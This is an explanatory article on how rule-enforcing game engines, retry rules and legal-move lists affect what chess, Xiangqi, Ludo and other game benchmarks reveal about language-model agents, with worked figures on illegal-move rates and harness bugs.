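# Rule-enforcing game engines versus free-form play as tests of language-model agents

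## Two ways to set up a game for a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, having learned from an enormous body of writing how text, including chess games, tends to continue. Researchers test these models on chess, poker, card games such as Magic: The Gathering, tabletop games with long rulebooks, and newly invented puzzles. In some tests, a separate program keeps the board and blocks illegal moves. In others, no program does this, and the model has to keep track of the position and apply the rules by itself.

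*Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google's August 2025 announcement of a public tournament platform called the Kaggle Game Arena, makes the usual case for testing models with games. Success in a game is unambiguous, and a stronger opponent makes the test harder. With a fixed set of questions, it can be hard to know whether a model is solving the problems or remembering answers from its training. This argument doesn't specify who is responsible for enforcing the rules during play, which affects what a result means.

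### How text becomes a move

A model that only reads and writes text cannot see a board or move a piece, so someone has to describe the position in words or symbols, send the description, read the reply and carry out the move. In a casual chat a person does this by hand, but an organised test uses a harness, the code between model and game that writes the prompts, reads the answers and handles errors. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "glue" between a model and its task. Google's announcement also counts enforcing the rules as part of a harness's function, which is true of Google's own harnesses but not of every one.

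Chess already has a compact way of writing a position as text, Forsyth–Edwards Notation or FEN. The starting position looks like this:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Lowercase letters are Black's pieces, capitals are White's, and each 8 is an empty row. The "w" means White is to move, and "KQkq" means both players may still castle on either side. If a model's training data includes a lot of writing about chess, it will include many such strings.

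Google DeepMind's *Game Arena* code for the Kaggle platform shows the usual cycle. According to its documentation, OpenSpiel, a program that implements many games, keeps track of the position. The harness writes a prompt that gives the position, in FEN chess notation by default, and names the player to move. It can also list the moves so far or the legal moves. The prompt includes an instruction to end the reply with a line such as "Final Answer:" followed by the move. A parser searches the reply for that line, extracts the move and compares it with the legal ones. OpenSpiel then updates the position, and the cycle repeats for the other player.

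Harnesses differ considerably in the information they give the model. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) provides a readable description of the position and a list of every legal move. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the model has to request this information. On each turn it can ask for the board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move, and it receives no game history unless the experimenters add one. The harness for the puzzles in *Witness* (2026) prints the board as rows of characters and includes a record of recent attempts and a notepad where the model can keep its guesses about how the puzzle works. The model can submit up to 16 actions at once.

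In all of these, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A language model that works in an environment this way is a language-model agent. Lou and colleagues point out that people often use "agent" for the model and the harness together, with good reason, because both affect the score. If a model in *Witness* sends no actions, for example, the harness performs a random one, which counts against the model's budget like any other.

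### State, legal moves and the referee

The state of a game is everything about it at one moment that affects what may happen next. In chess, this includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and whether each side may still castle, a joint move of king and rook that is legal only if neither has moved before. It also includes whether a pawn has just advanced two squares, because an enemy pawn may then be able to capture it in passing. A plain drawing of the board shows only where the pieces stand. When Kolasani and colleagues ran a version of their test in which models could not request the legal moves, they switched to FEN because their usual drawing didn't show castling rights.

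In card games, a player may see only part of the state. The harness in *Words to World* (2026) keeps the full state of the card games Hanabi and Regicide and the board game Pandemic, shows the model what a player in its seat would see, and lists the available actions.

A legal move is one that the rules permit in the actual state of the game. A player who has lost track of the position may choose an illegal move that would be legal on the board they imagine. The referee decides whether a move is legal, and can be a program, a person or another language model. A rules engine is a program that acts as referee, holds the state and applies the consequences of each move. These are separate jobs, and a test can help a model with only some of them.

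### A bishop behind its own pawn

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Each of the eight pawns can move forward one or two squares, each of the two knights can jump to either of two squares, and the other pieces are blocked.

Suppose that a model playing White answers "bishop to b5". Only the bishop on f1 could ever reach that square, and it is blocked by White's own pawn on e2, since bishops cannot jump. The move would be good later in the game. It is one of the best-known moves in chess, usually played as White's third, after the pawn has left e2.

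**In a plain chat with no checker**, what happens next depends on the other player. An opponent who knows chess and is paying attention will object, and so acts as the referee. An opponent who misses the problem, as another language model prone to the same error would, replies to the move, perhaps with pawn to c6, which attacks a bishop on b5. The players now have no agreed position. One may think the bishop passed through the pawn while the other thinks the pawn is gone, and they may not discover the difference for several moves. Every later prompt includes the illegal move in the game's history, and later answers build on it. The final transcript records the move without marking it as illegal, so somebody has to replay the game to find it.

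**With an engine that rejects the move**, the harness translates the answer into "f1b5", which is the starting square followed by the destination square in UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation, and passes it on. The engine finds the move illegal and leaves the board unchanged, and the harness prompts the model again. In Kolasani and colleagues' set-up, the new message begins "Failed to make move: illegal uci" and then gives the rejected move and the current position in FEN. Kaggle's guide *Create an LLM Harness* suggests quoting the move back to the model, stating that it is illegal, and telling the model to reconsider the rules and the position. Google DeepMind's harness can be set to repeat the original prompt unchanged, add a notice that the last move was illegal, or add the reason as well. For the bishop, the reason would be that a pawn on e2 is in the way, which the model had overlooked.

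Suppose the model now answers "e2e4", moving that same pawn two squares forward. The engine accepts the move, and bishop to b5 will be legal on the next turn. The harness's log contains one illegal attempt and one legal move. The ordinary score of the game lists only the moves played, so it omits the illegal attempt.

Whoever writes the harness decides the penalty for an illegal move, so the same move could go unpunished in one harness and lose the game in another. Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts before the model loses the game. Kaggle's framework allows two calls to the model in total by default. Google DeepMind's harness also has a majority-voting mode, which collects several answers to the same prompt and takes the most frequent; if that answer is illegal, the model loses the game at once.

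**With a list of the 20 legal moves**, the model has to choose from the list. The prompt in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the rules, the position and the legal options, and requires the reply to end with the exact text of one of them. The model can still write a move that isn't listed, in which case the harness has to reject the answer. Bishop to b5 is not one of the 20 moves, so a model that would otherwise have played it picks another, perhaps knight to f3. The log then contains a sensible opening move, and a reader can't tell whether the model knew that the bishop was stuck or simply found no bishop moves on the list.

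The model has the same grasp of chess and the same weakness in each of these games. Its error becomes part of the game only in the chat, and the engine that rejects illegal moves is the only setup that labels it as an error.

A badly written parser can also hide the model's actual choice. If a model replies, "Knight to f3 is natural, but I prefer bishop to b5," code that scans the text for any legal move will find the knight move and play it, although the model had rejected it. Kaggle's guide therefore forbids extracting moves this way and requires programmers to accept only the move in the model's formal answer.

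### Enforced play and free-form play

In enforced play, a rules engine prevents illegal moves from taking effect. Both the rejecting engine and the list of 20 moves are examples. With the list, the model only needs to choose a move, while with the rejecting engine it must still work out what a bishop can do. In free-form play, such as the plain chat, no program checks the rules, so the model must understand and apply them itself.

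*LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It notes that much of language models' progress in playing games has come in environments that block illegal actions and keep the state up to date, and it asks how models manage with a rulebook and a picture of the table but no "legality checker".

People play the card game Magic: The Gathering both ways. Magic: The Gathering Arena, an online version, strictly enforces the rules. Cockatrice is a virtual table where players police themselves as they would with a friend in person, according to a commenter in the discussion of GregorStocks's *I taught LLMs to play Magic*. Two programmers in that discussion had set language models to play Magic, one with a rules engine and one without.

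### What a test is for

Designers disagree on how much help to give. Kaggle's guide advises against printing the legal moves, because a list lengthens the prompt, encourages mechanical picking, and makes some games trivial. In checkers, for instance, a player who can capture must do so, and noticing this is part of the game. The guide makes an exception only for options that the model cannot work out from what it can see. Lou and colleagues removed the lists of available moves from some of their games, reasoning that an agent in the real world often has to discover what is allowed from the response it gets. Kolasani and colleagues instead let models request the list, because failed moves would otherwise have pushed many models' scores to the bottom, where the test could not distinguish between them.

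Both choices are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. An engine helps someone who wants to know how well a model plans an attack, because games that would otherwise collapse on the first move last long enough for there to be an attack to judge. Someone who intends to leave an agent alone with a task may care much more about attempted illegal moves, such as the blocked bishop's, than about the attack. Lou and colleagues describe agents that attempt actions "strictly prohibited" by their environment, which they distinguish from merely poor actions. A person deciding whether to trust an agent would want to know about those attempts even if something stopped every one of them.

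A chessboard also differs from most of the places where agents might work. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that the Kaggle platform added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf because real decisions are rarely based on the perfect information a chess player has. Poker removes the perfect information, but a harness that enforces its rules still provides a referee that never misses an illegal move, which an agent at work might not have.

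We want to know an agent's capability, meaning how well it plays when something else enforces the rules, and its reliability, meaning how consistently it follows the rules when nothing forces it to. One game may not measure both. Which setup tells us more about each?

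## What a rules engine does, and how much of it a test can leave out

A rules engine does several jobs, and a tester can keep some and drop others, so two tests that enforce the rules can leave very different amounts of work to the model. In chess, software can store the position, display it, list the legal moves, check a proposed move, apply it, explain what is wrong with an illegal move, and set the penalty. The engine and the harness usually share these jobs. In Google DeepMind's code for the Kaggle Game Arena, OpenSpiel runs the game, while the harness determines how much of the game the model sees and how many attempts it gets.

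### States, moves and observations

Of the set *A* of all moves a player could write down, the game's rules determine the subset *L(s)* that is legal in the current state *s*. In chess, a move in UCI notation consists of a starting square and a different destination square, so *A* has 64 × 63 = 4,032 members if we ignore pawn promotions. In the starting position, *L(s)* has 20 members. The other 4,012 moves are illegal, including "f1b5", a blocked bishop move.

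A transition function, *T*, takes a state *s* and a legal move *a* and gives the next state, *T(s, a)*. With dice or a shuffled deck, it gives a probability for each possible next state instead. The player observes *O(s)*, which is the whole position in chess, and the player's own hand and the cards on the table in poker.

The engine stores the game by keeping the state *s* and displays it by sending *O(s)* to the player. It lists the legal moves *L(s)*, checks a move *a* by testing whether it belongs to *L(s)*, and applies the move by computing *T(s, a)*. It explains a rejection by naming the rule that excludes *a* from *L(s)*. The tester adds any penalty for proposing an illegal move, because neither *L* nor *T* defines one.

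A player without these services has to work out the state of the game and then the legal moves, and it can go wrong at either step. A model that plays an illegal bishop move to b5 may have forgotten the pawn on e2, or it may believe that bishops can jump. Displaying the board helps with the forgotten pawn but not with the false belief. A list of legal moves prevents both errors for one turn. A legality check keeps the illegal move off the board, but the model learns only that this move is illegal, so neither error is corrected.

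Displaying the state can also reveal too much. In dark hex, a board game in which neither player can see all of the opponent's stones, each player has a different *O(s)*. Kaggle's guide to reviewing harnesses warns that code that reads the shared state can print the opponent's hidden stones in the prompt. The engine would still enforce every rule, but the players would be playing a different game because they could see those stones.

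Some moves are impossible to list. In one of Kaggle's word games, a player invents a clue for a teammate, and any suitable word might do. The harness for that game supplies a set of legal moves only on the turns when the teammate picks from the words on the table.

### From most help to least

Harnesses combine these services in many ways, but six common designs run roughly from the most help to the least.

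A model that picks its move from a list of legal moves hardly needs to know the rules. In Game Reasoning Arena, the player answers with a number, and the framework checks it against OpenSpiel's set of legal moves (section *Game Loop & Environment Design*). Kolasani and colleagues' chess test provides a list of legal moves on request, so a model can play without it and look only when unsure.

Kaggle's standard design checks the model's move and allows a retry, but the prompt describes the rules without listing the legal moves. Kaggle asks each programmer to write one function that extracts the legal moves from the engine's data, another that builds the prompt and a third that reads the reply. The framework then compares the reply with the legal moves. Kaggle tells programmers to leave the list out of the retry prompt too.

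Immediate forfeit for an illegal move, as in Google DeepMind's majority-voting mode, is harsher. The hobby benchmark chessbenchllm is slightly more lenient. It allows one retry and treats a second illegal move as a forfeit, citing the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation.

With a **hidden board**, an engine still checks each move, but the model has to remember the position. With **no engine**, the model has to do everything, unless the other player helps.

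| Design | What the model receives | What follows an illegal move | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | Position and all legal moves | Rejection | Game Reasoning Arena |
| List on request | Position and legal moves, if it asks | Rejection; loss after three failed attempts | Kolasani and colleagues |
| Check with retries, no list | Position and a notice of the error | One more attempt by default | Kaggle |
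| Check with immediate forfeit | Position, with a list optional | Loss of the game | Google DeepMind's majority voting |
| Hidden board | Starting position, then only the moves and their effects | Rejection; loss after repeated errors | XiangqiBench's restricted setting, described below |
| No engine | Whatever the players write | Nothing, unless a player objects | A plain chat |

The order is only rough, because a test that hides the board but doesn't penalize mistakes may be harder or easier than one that shows the board and penalizes every mistake, depending on the model.

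The number of attempts a model gets at each move can greatly change how often it finishes a game. Suppose that a model proposes an illegal move 5% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the last. If one illegal move loses the game, the model has about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves. With two attempts at each move, the chance rises to 90%, and with three it is 99.5%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has misread the board may misread it again, and a rejection may help it notice the mistake. Still, the same 5% error rate could end most games or very few, depending on how many attempts are allowed. In Kaggle's chess competition, according to Lou and colleagues (2026), 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves.

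Retries can also be missing from the record. Kaggle's replay files keep the model's final successful reply and omit the failed ones unless the programmer turns on a setting. Someone who downloads a file saved without that setting can judge how well the model played, but not how often the checker rejected a reply.

### Lists and masks before language-model agents

Researchers were supplying agents with legal moves before they tested today's language models on games. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, a program that lets a learning agent play text adventures such as Zork. Players type commands in English, and most combinations of words do nothing. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. Jericho can therefore supply a list of valid actions, which it finds by trying candidate commands and checking which change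 the game world.

Hausknecht and colleagues called this a "handicap", meaning an allowance, as in golf, and asked researchers to state which handicaps their agents used. That was sensible, particularly for text adventures, where an action counts as valid only if it does something. An unexpected command on the list of valid actions may therefore reveal the solution to a puzzle. A list of legal chess moves reveals less, because a legal move may still be terrible.

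In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the usual aid is an invalid-action mask. The agent's network scores every action, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces each invalid action's score with a huge negative number, which makes the action's probability practically zero. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that this is mathematically sound and found that masking became more important as the number of invalid actions grew.

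They then removed the mask from agents that had trained with it. The agents, which had learned to gather resources in a simple strategy game, could still do some of the job, but they did it worse and attempted invalid actions. This happens because a masked action has no effect on the outcome, so training produces no signal to lower the action's original score. The agent learns which permitted actions are good, but it isn't directly taught which actions the rules forbid.

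A language model choosing from a list of legal moves, by contrast, may have learned the rules of chess from its training data, but its score with the list is no better evidence that it knows them.

### Taking the board away in Chinese chess

Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, removed several services together and then ran a smaller experiment to find out which ones mattered. Their benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 endgames from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in which the red side can force checkmate. A language model plays Red against a strong chess program. Each of 12 models played every position three times in each of two settings.

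In the "Sighted" setting, the model receives the updated board and the legal moves after every move. It can also try out a sequence of moves on a copy of the board, though it has to supply the opponent's replies itself. In the "Restricted" setting, the model receives the board once. After that it receives each move, any capture and a count of the remaining pieces, but no list of legal moves and no copy of the board to try moves on. A rules engine checks every move in both settings.

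The average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 12 models, fell from 22.1% to 14.0%, and GPT-5.5 from 9.0% to 3.4%.

Chai and colleagues count rejected moves separately from games that ended because of them. In the Sighted setting, the engine rejected 758 moves, and after 88% of these the model made a legal move within its next three actions. In the Restricted setting, the engine rejected 5,850 moves, and the models recovered from 39%. Models used up their allowance of illegal moves in 12 of the 4,284 Sighted games and 1,178 of the 4,284 Restricted games.

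Models varied widely around these averages in how much the retry rule helped them. It made practically no difference to Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5, which each forfeited more than 300 of their 357 Restricted games before making a single move. But the four models with the most Sighted wins recovered from at least 88% of their rejected moves in both settings.

These results may be due partly to a flaw in the Restricted prompt, not just to the missing board. The prompt described the normal opening position, but the first message then showed an endgame. Of the moves that the engine rejected on the first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only in the normal opening, so many of the models were apparently following the wrong description.

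Chai and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with one corrected prompt, varying only the board updates and the commands for inspecting the board or trying out moves. They used 20 positions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had won at least once and 21 that GPT-5.5 had won at least once. The table shows the share of games won, alongside the original Restricted results on the same positions.

| Help available | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
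|---|---|---|
| Board updates and commands | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Board updates only | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Commands only | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original Restricted setting | 20.0% | 9.5% |

Without either form of help, the two models won almost as often as they did with both forms, and far more often than in the original Restricted setting. Each figure comes from only about 60 games, so the smaller differences may be noise, and it is not clear why the models did worse with board updates alone than with no help. But the missing board clearly did not cause most of the original drop.

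Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 attempted illegal moves at least four times as often without the help. The engine rejected 1.7% of Gemini's moves with full help and 6.9% with none, while GPT-5.5's share rose from 0.3% to 3.6%. Someone who looked only at wins would miss this increase and conclude that both models could manage nearly as well without seeing the board.

Even in the Sighted setting, models often tried illegal sequences of moves on the practice board. Single moves there were legal 96.3% of the time, but sequences of three or four moves were legal throughout only 47.6% of the time, and sequences of five to eight only 37.4%. A legal-move list covers the current state, *L(s)*, but planning requires the legal moves in states the game hasn't reached yet, such as *L(T(s, a))*, which the model has to work out for itself. Enforced play therefore still tests knowledge of the rules to some extent,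 because a plan that depends on an illegal move will fail when the model tries to play that move. The figures aren't a pure measure of this knowledge, since stronger and weaker models tried sequences of different lengths.

### Engines that keep the rules to themselves

An engine can enforce rules that the player hasn't seen. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. In the notation above, the model has to infer *T* from a series of observations. This is still enforced play, because a program decides what every action does. But it provides less help with the rules than a chess test with no legal-move list, since most models at least know what checkmate is.

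Current models can do this very well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% with the standard harness and up to 99.9% with a more helpful one. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100%, also with the more helpful harness.

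Both harnesses used the same games and rules but handled memory differently. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work. At the "medium" reasoning setting, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 98.4%. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, as the title of its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests. Two harnesses can therefore produce very different scores even when they enforce the same rules, so a study of enforcement needs to hold memory constant.

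Sometimes a harness leaves out a rule by accident. Lines of Action is a board game in which each player tries to join all their pieces into one group. In Kaggle's version, models were told that there were no draws in normal play, but the engine declared a draw when a position repeated. Kaggle found that 282 of 5,164 games, or 5.5%, had ended that way. In a word game, only the guesser was told about a bonus guess, so the other player's clues tended to cover one word too few. In such games, a model that plays sensibly by the rules it was given may look like a poor strategist.

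### Engines that replace a move or get a rule wrong

Some harnesses respond to an illegal move by playing a different one. MOSAIC's *Chess LLM Worker*, a component for running language models in a chess environment, asks the model to try again with corrective feedback, and plays a random legal move if the retries fail. This is also enforced play, since the illegal move never takes effect. But the result of the game then depends partly on random moves, and the model has to continue from positions created by moves it did not choose.

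MOSAIC documents its substitution, but Kaggle found that several of its own harnesses had been substituting moves by mistake. When a model gave an illegal answer, the parser picked a legal move from elsewhere in the reply. In the board game Havannah, this happened 7,477 times across 1,481 of 2,008 games (74%) and affected every model in the data. The next prompt then listed the substitute in the history as the model's own move. The games looked clean because every recorded move was legal.

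For a study of reliability, an engine that silently replaces illegal moves is worse than no engine. In a plain chat, an illegal move stays in the transcript, where a reader can find it later. After a silent replacement, the reader can find it only if someone saved the model's full reply to compare with the move on the board.

An engine's rules can also be wrong, or at least unusual. According to Kaggle, the standard rules of Lines of Action give the win to the opponent when a move connects both players' groups at once, but OpenSpiel gives it to the player who moved. Kaggle advises describing OpenSpiel's version in the prompt, because OpenSpiel decides the result. This is fair to the model as long as the prompt is explicit. Otherwise, a model that relies on the standard rules will lose points for following them correctly.

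XiangqiBench had a subtler fault. After each move, the harness reported whether the player had put the opposing general in check, but a programming error made all 57,000 of these reports say "No", even after a checkmate. The engine still determined correctly which moves were legal, and the board remained correct. The engine labelled every checkmate as a stalemate, but this didn't change the winner, because in Xiangqi a player with no legal move loses either way.

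The error did disable the rule against perpetual check, under which a player who keeps repeating checks loses. When Chai and colleagues replayed the games with a simplified version of the rule, 20 draws became wins for the models, and Sighted wins rose from 164 to 178. Relabelling the results could not show how the models would have played if the reports had been accurate. *L* and *T* were right, but the observation and the scoring were wrong, so a test of the legality checker alone would have missed the error.

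### Answer formats and advice

A harness also has rules about how to format an answer, and breaking them is different from breaking the rules of the game. A model that writes "I'll bring my knight out" has proposed a sensible move, but a program that requires "g1f3" cannot play it. This format error may matter a great deal to someone who wants to connect the model to other software, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstands chess.

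Kaggle's harness sends the model different messages for illegal moves and unreadable ones. It quotes the move back only if it is readable but illegal. If it can't find a move at all, it shows the model the last 500 characters of its reply and repeats the required format with an example. A single message for both cases would either fail to explain the format error or distract the model from the illegal move.

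Counting illegal moves and missing commands together can make a strong player look careless about the rules. In XiangqiBench, Qwen 3.7 Max won more Sighted games than all but two other models, yet it lost 91 of its games (25.5%) through these two errors. Only 12 Sighted games across all 12 models ended at the limit for illegal moves, so at least 79 of Qwen's 91 losses came from failing to issue a command.

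Advice about strategy changes which legal move a model prefers. Kaggle allows a prompt to explain that capturing pieces wins the game, if that is one of the rules, but not to recommend controlling the centre. XiangqiBench's Sighted prompt included the kind of advice Kaggle rules out, with an instruction to look for a forced checkmate and a warning that quiet moves usually throw away the win. The Restricted prompt gave only general instructions for playing without a board. The models' first moves matched the reference solution 26.1% of the time in the Sighted setting and 15.1% in the Restricted setting. Some of that difference may come from the advice rather than from seeing the board.

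## Counting illegal moves and what the count means

A model's legality rate is the share of its answers that are legal moves in the actual state of the game. A harness can calculate it from the number of answers and the number of rejections, but experimenters differ in what they count, so the same play can produce very different numbers. Some count only the first attempt at each move, which measures the model before it gets any feedback, while others include retries. Some report the share of games that contain an illegal move, or the share of losses caused by illegal moves.

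### Three causes of a rejected answer

A harness may reject an answer because no move can be parsed from it, because the model misunderstands a rule, or because the model has tracked the position incorrectly and picked a move that would be legal only in its version. Clearer instructions about the answer format would fix parsing failures but wouldn't help a model that has lost track of a pawn.

A count of rejections isn't enough to separate these causes, but a log often is if it records the model's full reply, the true position at the time and the engine's reason for refusing the move. Kolasani and colleagues log the position in FEN and record figures for every move. The public dataset for *MINDGAMES* (2026), a study of a competition between language-model agents, preserves the exact text of each invalid action.

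The log shows a format error if the parser found no move in the reply. When the parser did find a move but it was illegal, the experimenter can check whether it would be legal on other boards. A move that would have been legal two turns earlier suggests that the model was working from an old position. A similar check exposed the faulty prompt in XiangqiBench.

Some moves are illegal in every chess position. Of the 4,032 ordered pairs of different squares in UCI notation, only 1,792 are a queen's or knight's move apart, and no piece can ever make the other 2,240 moves. A model that proposes one of these has got a rule wrong or written the wrong square, since a mistake about where the pieces are could not explain the error.

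The blocked bishop's move to b5 is harder to classify, because the model could have made it by getting the rule wrong or by losing track of the board. A model that sends bishops through other pieces all game long probably has the rule wrong, while one that does so only after many exchanges has probably lost track of the board. The experimenter can also ask the model to write out the position in a copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect the game.

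Sometimes a model can write out the board, state a rule correctly and still break it. For example, a chess piece that shields its own king from attack may not move out of the way, but to notice that a piece is shielding the king, the model has to trace every enemy line of attack that leads there. Missing one is more like an arithmetic slip than a misunderstanding of the rule.

### From one move to a whole game

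Let *p* be the chance that a model's answer is both readable and legal, and let *T* be the number of moves it makes in a game. If the answers are independent, the chance of a clean game, one the model completes without an illegal move or format error, is *p* to the power *T*.

Retries can let the model finish a game, but they don't make the game clean. If a model gets three independent attempts at each move, it loses the game only when all three fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)³ at each move. The table gives the results for a game of 40 moves.

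| Legality per answer | Clean game | Finished game, three independent attempts | Finished game, mistake always repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13% | 99.5% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 99.996% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 96% | over 99.999% | 96% |

To have a 95% chance of completing a 40-move game without an illegal move, a model must answer with a legal move about 99.87% of the time, or make one error in roughly 780 answers. Small differences in the legal-move rate therefore matter a great deal when the rate is near 100%.

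A single game is weak evidence about *p*. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* reports one game against each of the major models of the time, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 finished without hallucinating. A model that makes legal moves only 95% of the time would still get through a 40-move game without an illegal one about once in eight tries.

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly, and they may not be. Suppose a model plays nine games without an illegal move, but half its moves are illegal in a tenth game of the same length. Its legality rate is 95%, but 90% of its games are clean, not the 13% that the formula gives. Experimenters who have the logs should count the clean games directly. The formula is useful only when nobody has published that count.

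### What retries hide

Let *r* be the chance that a retry fails after the previous attempt failed, which covers the cases between independent retries and repeated mistakes. With three attempts, the chance of losing the game at any one move is (1 − *p*) × *r*². A model whose first attempt is legal 95% of the time finishes 99.5% of its games if *r* is 0.05, as in the table, about 60% if *r* is 0.5, and 13% if *r* is 1.

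The value of *r* depends on what caused the error and how the harness responds. A model that didn't put its final answer on the required line will usually do so after a reminder, so retries hide most format errors. They also hide occasional oversights, particularly if the harness explains what was wrong. But if the harness resends the same prompt to a deterministic model, it will likely get the same illegal move until the attempts run out.

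A retry can also hide a false belief about the rules. If a model tries to jump a bishop over another piece, it can continue the game by choosing a legal pawn move on its second attempt, without correcting the belief. A harness should therefore report how often first attempts were legal, alongside the number of games forfeited.

### Why 78% of losses is not 78% of moves

Illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's 2025 chess competition. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign of a disconnect between the model's apparent understanding of the game and its ability to follow the rules.

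This percentage doesn't measure how often the model tried an illegal move. If a player loses 78% of its games through illegal moves and the rest on the board after 40 moves, its error rate per answer is only about 4% under a harness that allows one attempt per move, about 19% with two independent attempts, and about 33% with three. The percentage also depends on how well the model plays otherwise, because a model that never got checkmated would lose only through illegal moves, however rare they were.

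The hobby benchmark chessbenchllm gives a per-move rate for the same model in a different harness. Its leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off made a legal move on its first attempt 95.3% of the time across 287 games. Without retries, that rate would give it about a 15% chance of playing a 40-move game without an illegal move. A model can therefore lose most of its games through illegal moves even when the great majority of its moves are legal.

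Kelly reported in 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top ratings on Kaggle's chess leaderboard, well above the Gemini 2.5 generation. Ratings combine legality with skill, so they alone don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer illegal moves. But on chessbenchllm, 92.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves were legal, compared with 99.7% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

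### Guessing legally in Ludo

Legality rates are also hard to compare across games, because a random move is more likely to be legal in some games than in others. At the start of a chess game, a random pair of squares is a legal move about once in 200 tries. In Ludo, a dice game in which each player races four pieces around a board, the player only has to name a piece, so a random guess will often be legal.

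*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six language models on 480 Ludo positions, 40 in each of 12 categories. The prompt contained the rules, the position and the dice roll, but no list of legal moves. The model replied with the number of a piece and a reason. If the answer was invalid, the harness recorded the error and substituted a random legal move. Because each position stood alone, the models didn't have to remember earlier moves.

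Jain and Kumar counted any answer that didn't match a legal piece as illegal, so their count combines format errors with broken rules. The average rate of illegal answers was below 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 4% for Qwen-Plus, 8% for Llama 4 Scout, 10% for Gemma 3 12B and about 40% for Qwen 2.5 7B. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026.

Qwen-Plus made nearly all its errors in one category. A Ludo piece has to reach the final square by an exact roll, and in the "overshoot" positions one piece was too close to the end to use the number on the dice. Qwen-Plus gave an illegal answer in 43% of these positions, 3% of positions with a blocked piece and none of the other positions in Jain and Kumar's table. This looks much more like trouble with one rule than general carelessness, but the 4% average doesn't show the difference.

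Qwen 2.5 7B failed in most categories. It failed in 55% of the overshoot positions and 68% of those that offered a choice between capturing a piece and moving one towards home. But it made no errors in the three categories where the roll was a six. Jain and Kumar suggest that these decisions were simpler for a weak model. Another possible explanation is that a six also lets pieces leave their starting area, so more of the four possible answers are legal. A baseline that named pieces at random would show how much of the perfect score was luck.

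Following the rules didn't make the models good at Ludo. Each of the six chose the same piece as a look-ahead search program only 40% to 46% of the time. The two most reliable models had nearly opposite styles. DeepSeek-Chat usually brought out new pieces, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to advance those already on the board.

### Different games, different errors

*MINDGAMES* describes a 2025 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that drew 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played four games through TextArena, a program that runs text games and checks the players' actions. In the final stage, the share of games with at least one recorded error ranged from zero to just over half.

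| Game | Games played | Games with an error | Main errors | Response to an invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | 114 format errors, 11 illegal allocations of troops | One retry, then loss |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | 339 illegal clues | Immediate loss |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | 399 invalid moves, 45 attempts to protect eliminated players | Often corrected; otherwise one retry |
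| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | None recorded | Replaced with "cooperate" |

In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of troops among three battlefields, most errors were answers in the wrong format. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find words on the table, the illegal clues revealed those words directly. Secret Mafia requires players to remember who is still in the game. Trying to protect someone who has already been eliminated would have been legal earlier, so a player who does this is clearly acting on an outdated state. *MINDGAMES* attributes the other 399 invalid moves to outdated states as well, though the label "invalid move" doesn't establish that.

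The games' error rates differ partly because their harnesses handled errors differently. Codenames ended at the first illegal clue, whereas an error in Colonel Blotto was apparently counted only if the retry also failed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate with the others or betray them, and the program treated every unreadable choice as cooperation. An agent that wrote nonsense in every round would therefore be recorded as cooperating every time and making no errors.

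A rate per game also counts errors by any player at the table. RLGaming's agent, which ranked first in Secret Mafia among agents built on small open models, made an error in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129 of them, and those errors ended 61 games. The agent followed the rules better than its opponents, but much of its success may have come from simply avoiding errors until an opponent made one, because Secret Mafia games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average instead of the usual 8 to 12.

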